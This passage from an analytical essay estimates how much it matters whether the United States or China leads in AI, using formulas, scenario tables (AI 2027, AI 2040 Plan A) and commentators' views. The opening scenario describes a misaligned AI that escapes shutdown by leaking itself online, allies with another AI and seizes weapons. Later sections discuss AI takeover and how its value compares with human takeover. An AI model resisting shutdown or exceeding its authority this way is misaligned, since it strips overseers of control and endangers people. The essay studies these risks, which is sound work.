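Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI. China is ahead for a few weeks. After the US president orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, it leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America wants to dominate the world. More than a dozen accept, and it gains control of some of their weapons. The United States regains a narrow lead with Elara-3, an aligned model from one of OpenBrain's competitors. The three AIs then negotiate. China's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter to manage for the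 United States and its allies. The CCP falls later, as in *AI 2027*, and the United States leads a world government.

If value is proportional to resources and the misaligned AIs create no value, a human future that would be worth 0.8 with all of space is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 with a quarter of it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the American side keeps most of space, the same future would be worth more than 0.40. America ends up running the world in both scenarios, so the difference must come from how much the misaligned AIs can extract. They extract more in this scenario because Elara-3 wants to avoid a war, even though it would probably win.

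If the United States and China swapped roles, China would control the Earth and a quarter of space, but the swap might also remove the reason humans keep anything. That reason is that when Agent-4 proves untrustworthy, the US president can turn to a competitor that valued reliability over speed. China has no such alternative in either story because it has merged its efforts around one company. OscarD counted such a merger as a weak argument in China's favour, but in this story it would make a single company's mistake potentially fatal.

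### Futures without a winner

Most endings in these stories have a decisive winner, human or AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. Its two main variables are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many develop advanced AI; which country leads is not one of them.

In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data and AI improves more slowly. American and Chinese companies lead the field, but policymakers in both countries stop expecting a decisive military advantage, which puts d near zero. In the better of its two endings, AI becomes cheap, widely available and fairly ordinary by 2029. In the other, an American company releases a powerful model's weights, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread until the United States, the EU and China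 ban the publication of large models. A Chinese company could have caused the same damage, since Chinese labs often release their weights.

In "Plateau", AI progress levels off by late 2026, but Dario Amodei reported in September 2026 that it had sped up drastically. The scenario is still a useful reminder that a country can lead in AI for years without gaining control of anything.

In "Big AI", China falls behind because it lacks hardware, and a few companies come to dominate. One ending is about what would happen if they controlled AI so completely that even governments couldn't challenge them. If Chinese companies were in that position, the Chinese Communist Party would probably step in much earlier, so a Chinese lead could give power to the state instead of shareholders. Whether that would be an improvement depends on which of the two one would rather see in control.

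| Ending | Country ahead | Who holds power at the end | Effect of exchanging the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | United States | Misaligned AI | Almost none |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | United States | An American committee, or the public if it lets go; a misaligned AI has part of space | Large |
| Competing AIs | United States, after a brief Chinese lead | An American-led world government; misaligned AIs have three-quarters of space | Large on Earth, smaller in space |
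| "Plateau", both endings | No decisive leader | Nobody in particular | Small |
| "Big AI", corporate control | United States | A few companies | The state might replace the companies |

### The missing Chinese ending

China is not ahead at the end of any of these scenarios, so their endings hardly test whether it matters which country leads. American models stay slightly ahead even in the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios.

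The formula needs m and V for each country, but *AI 2027* has no ending that illustrates V for China. Its race ending illustrates A, and its slowdown ending illustrates V for the United States. The CCP never controls an aligned superintelligence in either ending. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* relieved that America won has therefore compared the American ending with a Chinese one they imagined.

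AI 2027's two endings do compare slowing down with racing, since both start from the same situation. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because slowing down leads to a better outcome partly because the AI Futures Project was looking for one. It wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control.

AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as written. The AI Futures Project describes the slowdown ending as its best guess about how humanity could "muddle through", with luck, intense work on alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The estimates of 70% and 20% come from Kokotajlo's and Alexander's general beliefs about AI and can't be derived from the plot.

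We also can't count the later scenario as independent support, because Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose its events and its author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after other endings ran into problems. The author was surprised that the two stories ended so similarly and wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

Still, scenarios like these can include steps that a general argument leaves out. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because it had to say what happens each month, it had to ask who sits on the committee and who can read the AI's logs. It also invited others to write their own branches and planned prizes for the best. A useful branch would start in September 2027, give DeepCent most of the world's chips, and follow the seven members of the party's Standing Committee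 as they decide whom their superintelligence should obey.

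## AI 2040: Plan A and the value of a share held by China

In July 2026, fifteen months after releasing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the CCP does end up with aligned superintelligence. It is called *Plan A* because it is the group's recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the group says it would otherwise have come, and neither country wins.

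Anyone who favors this bargain accepts that China will hold part of the future, perhaps permanently. Their support is some evidence of how bad they expect China's part to be, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How the two countries share power

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down about 98.5% of the existing ones. The chips go into data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit, so neither government has to trust the other. Both then raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They pause there and use the AIs to work on alignment. Companies must publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, which lets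 Chinese developers catch up.

In Plan A, the governments give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned. The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would refuse to help anyone stage a coup or launch missiles for no reason. An AI that blocks coups might keep the CCP in office for as long as the party likes, whereas a coup removes it in one ending of *AI 2027*.

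In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He called this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thought every alternative was worse. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a slightly lower range of 3–15% from individual team members.

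### Who would own the galaxies

The AI Futures Project moved its plans for space into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. The epilogue gives claims on space to individuals, who can sell them, rather than giving half of space to each country. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* calculates that each person's claim would cover about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. On that basis, China's 1.4 billion people would start with about 14%, and Americans with 3 or 4%.

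Those shares would change as people traded. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay criticising the epilogue, compares the tickets to the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The essay suggests banning all ticket sales. The commenter who valued the tickets doubts that many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy them all out.

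Chinese citizens also might not really own their tickets. Their government could presumably use its existing power over them to dictate what they do with a galaxy or whom they sell it to. In that case, the CCP might control the whole 14% without buying any of it.

China's share could also depend on bargaining power. Alexander expects each country to put its own values into its AIs, or let companies and individuals do so, and expects the AIs to settle any conflicts by bargaining among themselves. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the United States could use this to lock rivals out of space. A country in that position might not offer China a half share. But China makes far more robots and electricity than the United States,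 which would matter a lot if industry grew explosively.

Even on Earth there is no obvious way to divide things. Plan A caps how many robots each country can build, partly because small differences in growth add up quickly. In Alexander's example, if America and China started level and America grew by 150% a year while China grew by 100%, America would be nine times as large as China after ten years. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that the cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already has.

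An equal split is therefore a stand-in for whatever split the two countries would agree on. It is useful because people who argue about the plan often talk as if China would get half.

### What a willingness to share reveals

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to the plan that he was "100% fine with trading away half the lightcone", though he added that others may not be. (The lightcone here means the part of the universe we could ever reach.) He didn't endorse the plan as a whole. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum opposed the trade. Its author feared that a dictator could gain arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people as China settled its part of space, and thought this would be wrong even if their lives were worth living.

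We can't conclude from Mowshowitz's position that he thinks fairly well of the CCP. A man whose house is likely to burn down might give a stranger half of it in return for fire protection, even if he dislikes the stranger intensely. We would know only that he prefers half a house with protection to a whole house without it.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for sharing the universe with China. The calculation below is an illustration, and neither Mowshowitz nor the AI Futures Project has made it. Set the value of a future in which the United States controls everything at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. Let c be the value of China's half relative to America's half, so that c = 1 means the two are equally good and c = 0 means China's half is worth nothing. With Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe, the deal is worth

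0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5c)

Now suppose that the alternative is a race that the United States is sure to win. The only danger is loss of control, which has probability m, so the race is worth 1 − m. The deal is better if

c > (1 − m) ÷ 0.425 − 1

| Chance of losing control in a race (m) | Value of the race | The deal is better if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
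| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.29 |

At m = 0.3, someone who accepts the deal must think China's half would be at least about two-thirds as good as America's. At m = 0.5, the minimum falls to about a fifth. Above m = 0.575, the deal is better even if China creates nothing of value with its half, because America's half alone is worth more than a gamble on the whole.

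Mowshowitz says he is among those who think the odds are against us. If that means he puts m above 0.5, he could be willing to trade even with a very low opinion of a CCP-run future. The same willingness from someone who put m at 0.2 would imply a high opinion of CCP rule. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that AIs turning on us is "more likely than not" under current conditions, and he had earlier put the chance of doom at about 70%. If we use that figure for m, he could favour the deal even if he expected China's half to be somewhat worse than nothing.

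A reader can also start with a view of China and use the table to find how high m must be for the deal to be better. The first invented example valued an American future at 0.8 and a Chinese one at 0.2, which makes c 0.25, so the deal is better only if m is above about 0.47. That example put American m at 0.1, so someone who believed all of its numbers should reject the deal.

The figure of 10^52 people matters less to the argument than it appears to. If China's half could hold that many people, so could America's, and a catastrophe would lose both, so making the universe a thousand times larger would raise the value of the race and the deal by the same factor. The objection therefore depends on c, and it is strongest if c could be well below zero. If a dictator made China's share half as bad as America's is good (c = −0.5), m would have to be above 0.79 for the deal to be worth taking. The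 post leaves open whether this would happen, and allows that dictators might not use their resources for anything harmful.

The post describes a deal in which other countries promise to let a dictator do whatever he likes to everyone in his part of space. Some people would refuse to sign it even if they thought it produced the better expected outcome, much as they would refuse to hand over one prisoner to save two, and no value of c captures that objection.

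Because c is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the difference between the two values is. Values of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to the same decision about the deal as values of 0.008 and 0.002, so we can't learn from Mowshowitz's remark how much he thinks it matters which country leads.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. This is natural for a utilitarian who counts happy lives, but most people don't value things this way. Diminishing returns favour sharing. If you mainly want everyone now alive to be free, healthy and very rich, half the universe is nearly as good as all of it. Suppose America's half alone provides 90% of the value of the whole. The deal is then worth at least 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77 even if China's half is worthless, which beats a race whenever m is above about 0.24.

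*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* gives a reason to doubt that returns diminish this fast. Bigger mansions soon stop making people happier, but extra resources could also extend life, and someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. A person who wants to live as long as physically possible therefore values resources much as a utilitarian does.

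Whether the agreement lasts matters just as much. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself puts the chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If a failed deal merely put both countries back where they started, even a risk this high wouldn't move the break-even point, because the alternative to racing now would be a 52% chance of something better than a race and a 48% chance of a race.

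The result depends on whether the later race would be more dangerous than the original one. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the plan to holding back a fire outside a city while filling the city with wooden structures. The world would keep building computing power during the pause, so if the deal failed, AI might improve itself ten times as fast as it would have without a deal. Kokotajlo accepts that the later race could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He proposes making the build-up reversible by destroying the data centres built after the agreement if the deal breaks down.

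On the other hand, *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the danger may depend more on how much people know about alignment when the race restarts than on how fast the race goes, and by then people would have had years to study it.

An example shows how much this matters. It assumes a race with an m of 0.5 today, a 48% chance that the deal fails completely, and an American victory in the race that follows. The values of m after a failure are invented.

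| Chance of losing control after a failed deal | The deal is better if c is above |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (alignment research has helped) | −0.04 |
| 0.5 (nothing has changed) | 0.18 |
| 0.7 (the extra computing power has made it worse) | 0.61 |

This disagreement about what happens after a failure moves the break-even point more than most disagreements about the CCP would. However, Kokotajlo's 15% may already allow for some failed deals. If so, these figures include part of the risk twice.

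If the deal failed, the United States could also lose its lead, since Chinese developers would have spent years reading American research. If m stayed at 0.5 but each country had an even chance of winning the later race, the break-even c would rise from 0.18 to about 0.47. Friedman thinks the negotiations would fail over this, because the concessions that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is least likely to make. Alexander is more hopeful about China's side, because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

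Both governments would also be able to cripple each other's computing power, which the AI Futures Project hopes will deter cheating. Friedman replies that this could tempt a government to strike early in a crisis or during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critical essay, says the scenario has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to such an attack. When the two countries disagree in 2031 about whether to ban a new training method, their presidents bargain, threaten and yell over the phone. A member of the team replied that this was still a significant improvement on the status quo and invited better ideas. That may be true, but these problems probably account for some of the 48%.

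Assuming that the United States would certainly win a race makes racing look better than it is. If America had an 80% chance of winning and China 20%, with m at 0.3 whoever won, the break-even c would fall from 0.65 to about 0.47. The comparison also leaves out ways to reduce the danger without giving anything away. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If domestic regulation alone cut m from 0.5 to 0.4 and America still won, c would have to exceed 0.41 to justify sharing.

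An equal split, by contrast, probably makes the deal look worse than the split in the epilogue does. If the CCP controlled only 14% of space, and everyone else used their shares as well as Americans would, the deal would be worth 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.73 even if China's share were worth nothing. That is slightly better than a race with an m of 0.3. One commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A* would reject the assumption that everyone else would use their shares that well, because so many people are religious fundamentalists or other fanatics. Another expected even dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years, but a believer could tell an AI to keep him and his descendants faithful forever.

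### Dictatorship with and without a deal

The most important assumption may be that an American victory doesn't end in dictatorship. The AI Futures Project still thinks, as it did in *AI 2027*, that an American victory could easily end that way, even if the AIs are aligned. It suspects that the heads of the leading American companies understand this and carry on because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or his own rivals. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a president can't do much with nuclear missiles to win a domestic political struggle, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective for that purpose.

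Suppose an American victory has a 50% chance of producing a dictatorship that is exactly as bad as Chinese rule. The race is then worth

(1 − m) × (0.5 + 0.5c)

This is the same expression as for the deal, apart from the 0.85. The race gives an even chance of a free future or a dictatorship over everything, while the deal guarantees half of each. The deal is better when m exceeds 0.15, whatever one thinks of the CCP, provided c is above −1.

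The team can take dictatorship very seriously and still favor Plan A, which would leave a dictatorship in charge of half the universe. The forum post's author compares Plan A with a future in which no dictator has that much power, but the team doubts that a race would lead to such a future.

But this argument requires America's half to stay free under the deal, and some of the plan's critics don't think it would. To check that nobody is training forbidden models, inspectors would need physical access to almost all the world's AI hardware. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could then easily read nearly everything people do with AI, and that by the 2030s people would use AI for nearly everything. The plan allows some services that keep no record of what users type, but the strictest privacy guarantee would cover computing power equal to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips,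 while the equivalent of up to 100 billion would have no such protection. The plan also has elaborate measures to stop either country from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules.

If America's half also had a 50% chance of becoming a dictatorship as bad as China's, the deal would be worth 0.85 × (0.25 + 0.75c). With m at 0.3, c would have to exceed about 0.48, and much of the advantage of avoiding a race would be gone.

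The team member who replied said that surveillance would be even worse under the other plans, except a complete shutdown of AI research. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public could see how they trained it. The team member also said the plan would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on advanced open models. Alexander addressed the same complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, after several people called the chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

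The reply is fairly convincing about the United States, where courts and voters could use the extra information, but much less convincing about China. Friedman quotes the group's description of China as an actor in whom power would not concentrate "by default", and objects that this is true only of power over the world's most advanced AI. Inside China, AI could concentrate still more power in the party. Friedman also doubts that the Chinese state is capable of the openness the plan demands, because it is worst at allowing independent audits and credibly limiting the party's discretion. If Friedman is right, the years of the pause would give the party better tools for controlling its people before it received its share of space, and c would be lower at the end of the deal than at the start.

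### Rules for China's share

The epilogue limits what owners can do with their galaxies through universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. These rights would make the deal much easier to accept for someone who fears a negative c, because they target the worst things a ruler could do. If they raised c from −0.5 to 0, the m needed to justify the deal would fall from 0.79 to 0.575. The rights would do little to prevent a future that is merely dull or unfree.

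The bans would need precise definitions, and it might take a superintelligence to write them. One question in the group's supplement, for example, is what exactly a negative experience is. A member of the team said in *AI 2040 Plan A* that people should mostly leave such problems to the AIs by that stage. The same member agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and that the group should have thought about it more carefully.

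The rules would also have to work very far away. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), news that an aggressor had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies, so punishing offenders afterwards is hardly practical. The alternative it describes is to send a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft. China and the United States would each have to let guards they didn't control travel on their ships and overrule their settlers.

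## Why the estimates range from decisive to negligible

Two people can agree completely about the CCP and still differ tenfold over how much an American lead is worth. If both countries have the same chance m of losing control of their AI, the formula reduces to

effect = d × (1 − m) × (V for the United States − V for China)

The importance of which country leads is a product of three factors, so it is large only if the lead lasts, people stay in control and the American future is much better than the Chinese one. People who think leadership matters greatly therefore have to agree on all three points. Doubting any one of them is enough to conclude that leadership hardly matters, so people who hold that view may do so for different reasons.

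### The judgements side by side

| Author and date | Comparison | Preference | Deciding assumption | Numbers offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Chinese or Western dominance of AI | United States, very strongly | The CCP would spread its system, and AI won't turn on people | None |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Which country gets superintelligence first | United States, very strongly | A lead of about two years is militarily decisive | Length of lead |
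| Tegmark, 2024 | Racing to AGI or building only AI that people can control | Neither country | Nobody knows how to control AGI | None |
| Huang, July 2025 | Which country gets there first | Little or none | AI spreads like electricity | None |
| OscarD, October 2025 | Lasting dominance by either country | United States, by an uncertain amount | The best futures need moral progress, which pluralism helps | None |
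| Wei Dai, October 2025 | Lasting dominance by either country | China, slightly and with doubts | Western pluralism could protect people who want something horrific | None |
| Alexander, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, 2025 | Free countries or dictatorships getting there first | United States, more strongly the more powerful AI becomes | People can keep control at little cost | Cost of safety rules |
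| McCluskey, December 2025 | Eight ways power might change hands | United States, slightly | Today's governments tell us little about what follows superintelligence | None |
| CNAS, 2026 | Getting AGI first or second | United States, moderately | AGI doesn't turn into power automatically | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | An American lead of 12–24 months or near parity | United States, strongly | The leading country's political system shapes the rules | Length of lead |
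| *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, June 2026 | Either country winning | United States, barely | The CCP would restrain AI to protect its own power | None |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | A deal with China or a race | A deal | A race probably ends in loss of control or dictatorship | Risk of catastrophe |

None of the sources in the table quantifies the difference in value between an American and a Chinese lead. Their numbers describe the length of a lead, the burden of safety rules or the chance of disaster.

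The preferences are also hard to compare. Anthropic sounds far more worried than OscarD, but the difference OscarD describes could easily be larger, because he supposes that one country dominates permanently.

Tegmark and Huang both think it matters little which country leads, but they disagree about almost everything else. Tegmark expects AGI to overthrow every government on Earth, while Huang expects AI to become another utility.

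### Five sets of assumptions

The next table starts from the first invented example and changes its inputs to fit the main sceptical positions. A, the value of a future that AI takes over, is 0 throughout. None of the sceptical authors has endorsed the numbers.

| Position | m (US, China) | V (US, China) | d | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Control is unlikely | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
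| Leads don't last | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| The futures are similar | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| China is more careful | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.05 |

Aschenbrenner reasons much as in the first example. So does Amodei when he writes about a temporary lead becoming durable.

Tegmark thinks control is unlikely. The American future in that row is four times as good as the Chinese one, so someone with this view could dislike the CCP as much as Andreessen does. But there is a 90% chance that neither future happens. Reducing m, the probability of losing control, from 0.9 to 0.8 for the United States would add 0.08 to the expected value of an American lead, which is more than the gain from having the United States lead instead of China.

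Graylin and Huang doubt that a lead in AI would last, and CNAS shares that doubt less firmly. Even if Graylin gave China a V of zero, the effect would be only 0.07.

McCluskey's view is closest to the row in which the futures are similar, and Alexander's older post about Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg also belongs there. In that row, the lead lasts and people probably keep control, but the winner's nationality predicts little about what the winner does.

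The last row takes the argument of the June 2026 essay further than the essay does. In this row, the American future is better if it happens, but the American project loses control 70% of the time and the Chinese one only 40%. The expected values are 0.24 for the United States and 0.30 for China, so China comes out slightly ahead. The essay concludes only that a Chinese win wouldn't be much worse.

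Wei Dai's slight preference for China would also produce a negative number, though for a different reason. Suppose a pluralistic American future has an 80% chance of being worth 0.8 and a 20% chance of being worth −3, because somebody uses their freedom to build a hell. Its average is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.04

That is below the 0.2 for China in the first example. On these numbers, the CCP would be preferable even if m were zero in both countries.

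The four sceptical results lie within about a tenth of each other, but they support very different policies. If leadership matters little because control is unlikely, governments should stop the race, but if the reason is that leads don't last, they could let it run and concentrate on using AI well. A politician who hears several experts say that leadership matters little should ask each of them why before acting.

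Several moderate doubts can also combine to produce a low estimate. Someone who puts d at 0.5, m at 0.5 in both countries and the gap in V at 0.3 gets 0.075, which is close to Tegmark's result.

### What forecasters have and haven't asked

No forecasting platform, expert survey or tournament appears to have estimated how much better the future would be if one country led instead of the other. One reason is that forecasting platforms need questions that somebody can eventually check, and nobody will be able to compare the future that happens with the one that didn't.

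Forecasters have put numbers on things close to m. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk, most of them involved in AI safety, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the answers ran from 5% to 95%. If we treat these as values of m for both countries, and keep d and V from the first example, the effect of leadership is

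| Respondent | m | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Lower quartile | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Upper quartile | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Disagreement about m alone can therefore account for almost the whole range from decisive to negligible, but only if the most extreme responses are included. Half of the respondents have an m between 0.27 and 0.46, so most of them would need another reason, such as a low d, to think that leadership hardly matters.

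The survey is an imperfect measure of m. Its question covered disasters unrelated to AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One counted only futures in which few or no human values survive, while another thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. The organisers also invited people who already worry about these risks. A wider group of experts and practised forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed even more. Excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

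In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and the group leaned slightly towards less work on misaligned AI. One attendee was unimpressed by these results because the organisers had given people widely read memos arguing for that. Still, the answers suggest that many people who think about survival now also worry about V, though nobody asked them whether V differs between the United States and China.

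Researchers at Forethought have come closest to the question without putting a number on it. In *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill divides the prevention of autocracy after AGI into three tasks: keeping democracies democratic, making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves, and preventing autocracies from becoming dominant worldwide. The third task is a reason to want an American lead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have analysed how coups that use AI threaten the first. None of the four appears to have published a figure for how much it matters which country leads.

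Jamie Harris's 65% confidence that an American AGI would be preferable is compatible with almost any size of effect. If an American lead is worth 0.05 when Harris is right and −0.05 when he is wrong, the average is 0.015. If it is worth 0.5 when he is right and −0.1 when he is wrong, the average is 0.29.

### Aliens, dogs and AIs

The most specific published percentages for who should control the future come from two forum comments. On 23 December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt replied to Matthew Barnett under Barnett's post *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023; EA is effective altruism). Barnett had complained that people who fear AI takeover care too much about the human species as such.

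Greenblatt answered that he would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, which he thought would be 50–90% as valuable as human control. He would also be pretty happy handing it to dogs, if somebody made them as intelligent as humans in a reasonable way. But he expected AIs that had taken over to achieve only 10–30% of the value of human control. He had low confidence in these moral judgments, and stressed that his estimate for AIs applied only to those that had seized power.

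Barnett called it a bizarre view. AIs learn from human writing and from people who are trying to give them good values, so he thought they should end up closer to us than aliens would. Later in the exchange he offered his own rough ranking:

| Outcome | Share of value |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI built in 100 years | 25% |
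| Unaligned AI built tomorrow | 15% |

Barnett's figure for unaligned AI built tomorrow is within Greenblatt's range for AI takeover. The two argued at length and turned out to disagree mainly about how much delay matters. Barnett cares a lot about people alive now, most of whom would be dead in 100 years, whereas Greenblatt gives most weight to what happens to the rest of the universe.

These percentages don't measure how much it matters whether the United States or China leads, because "human control" is 100% by definition and neither man says which humans he means. Greenblatt wrote that he felt notably better about decisions made by current Western power structures and AI companies than about the motives AIs would probably get from training, but he didn't say how he felt about decisions made in Beijing.

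Greenblatt's figure for aliens is still a useful check on other people's estimates. The first example gives China's future a quarter of the value of America's. Anyone who accepts both figures has to think that the CCP would use the universe worse than aliens would. That could be true, because a small group that holds on to absolute power may be much worse than the average member of its species. But some alien civilisations would presumably be dictatorships too, and Greenblatt's figure should allow for them. If China's future were worth 50–90% of America's, the effect of leadership in the first example would fall from 0.50 to between 0.13 and 0.36.

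Greenblatt said he had spent about one working day comparing human control with AI control. He guessed that people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on the question. People have probably spent even less time on quantitative comparisons of two human governments.

### Davidson's argument that human takeover might be worse

Greenblatt considers AI takeover much worse than human control, but Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than takeover by a person or small group. Davidson first posted the argument in January 2025, and Forethought later published it as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

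He begins with training. Evolution favored humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still rewards this. Developers reward AIs for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch a person. So he expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

But Davidson points out that we are much less sure of AIs' values than of humans', so the AIs that seize power could be worse than the humans who do, even if AIs are better on average. Suppose, with invented scores for moral quality, that AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a bell curve. If only those who score below 30 seize power, the AIs that do so average about 14 and the humans about 26.

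Davidson then explains why this example may mislead. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect laws and other people's rights. An AI that takes over has clearly not learned to accept human control, but it may still have learned much of what its developers taught it about kindness, and might use its power fairly well. But humans who seize power are especially likely to be narcissistic or callous, and some are sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also thinks it matters a great deal that a superhuman AI would avoid stupid and disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

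He sees one serious problem with his optimism about training. Developers increasingly train AIs on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on success rather than decency. An AI trained mostly this way might care about finishing projects on schedule, and use most of the universe for something humans would consider worthless.

One commenter whose reply was collected with Forethought's argument thought Davidson would be right if aligning AI is easy, but not if it is hard, because training on outcomes makes an AI's goals much less predictable. Another reader concluded from the same arguments that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover. A third objected that extinction is permanent, whereas people living under a terrible ruler might someday escape. Barnett's view of human nature is also relevant, since a dictator who could replace everyone with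 funnier, friendlier and more obedient AIs might do so.

The argument compares kinds of ruler rather than countries, so it doesn't establish which country should lead. But it affects the estimate of each country's V. If an American lead would probably end with one executive in charge, and Davidson is right about such people, then V for the United States could be lower than A. The same applies to China if one leader controls the superintelligence. Davidson's argument therefore counts more against the country more likely to end up with a personal dictatorship. That is probably China, given how much power Xi already has, but the gap between the two countries depends on how well American institutions hold up.

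### Giving AI takeover some value

The earlier calculations set A at 0, which Greenblatt, Barnett and Davidson would all reject. Raising it adds the following amount to the gap in expected value between the United States and China:

A × (m for the United States − m for China)

If m is the same in both countries, this is zero. Tegmark can therefore conclude that the winner's nationality matters little without deciding how bad an AI takeover would be. The other positions change like this:

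| Position | A = 0 | A = 0.2 | A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Control is unlikely | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leads don't last | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The futures are similar | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| China is more careful | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Only the case for the more careful country changes much. With A at 0.2, China's advantage disappears because losing control is less bad. Applying Greenblatt's 10–30% to an American future worth 0.8 puts A between 0.08 and 0.24, and the effect in that row between −0.03 and 0.01. So an argument for a Chinese lead based on Chinese caution works only if an AI takeover would be close to worthless, or worse.

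When A is higher than a country's V, a future led by that country improves as the risk of losing control rises. In the first example V for China is 0.2, so anyone who believed A was 0.3 should hope that Chinese safety research fails. An Australian in the forum discussion about persuading a Chinese citizen took this attitude to both countries, saying he would rather take his chances with unaligned superintelligence than have either of them rule forever. Another participant replied that most people who live in the United States or China plainly don't feel that way.

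### Whose welfare, and for how long

The estimates would still differ somewhat even if everyone agreed on the facts. Greenblatt thinks nearly all the value in the long run will come from people or AIs deliberately trying to create it, not from ordinary consumption. He imagines that 10% of people want to use resources for the good of everyone and the other 90% mainly want status. The 90% might bid up the price of land on Earth or the prettiest stars and take little interest in computing power. The 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply and use it to run enormous numbers of happy minds.

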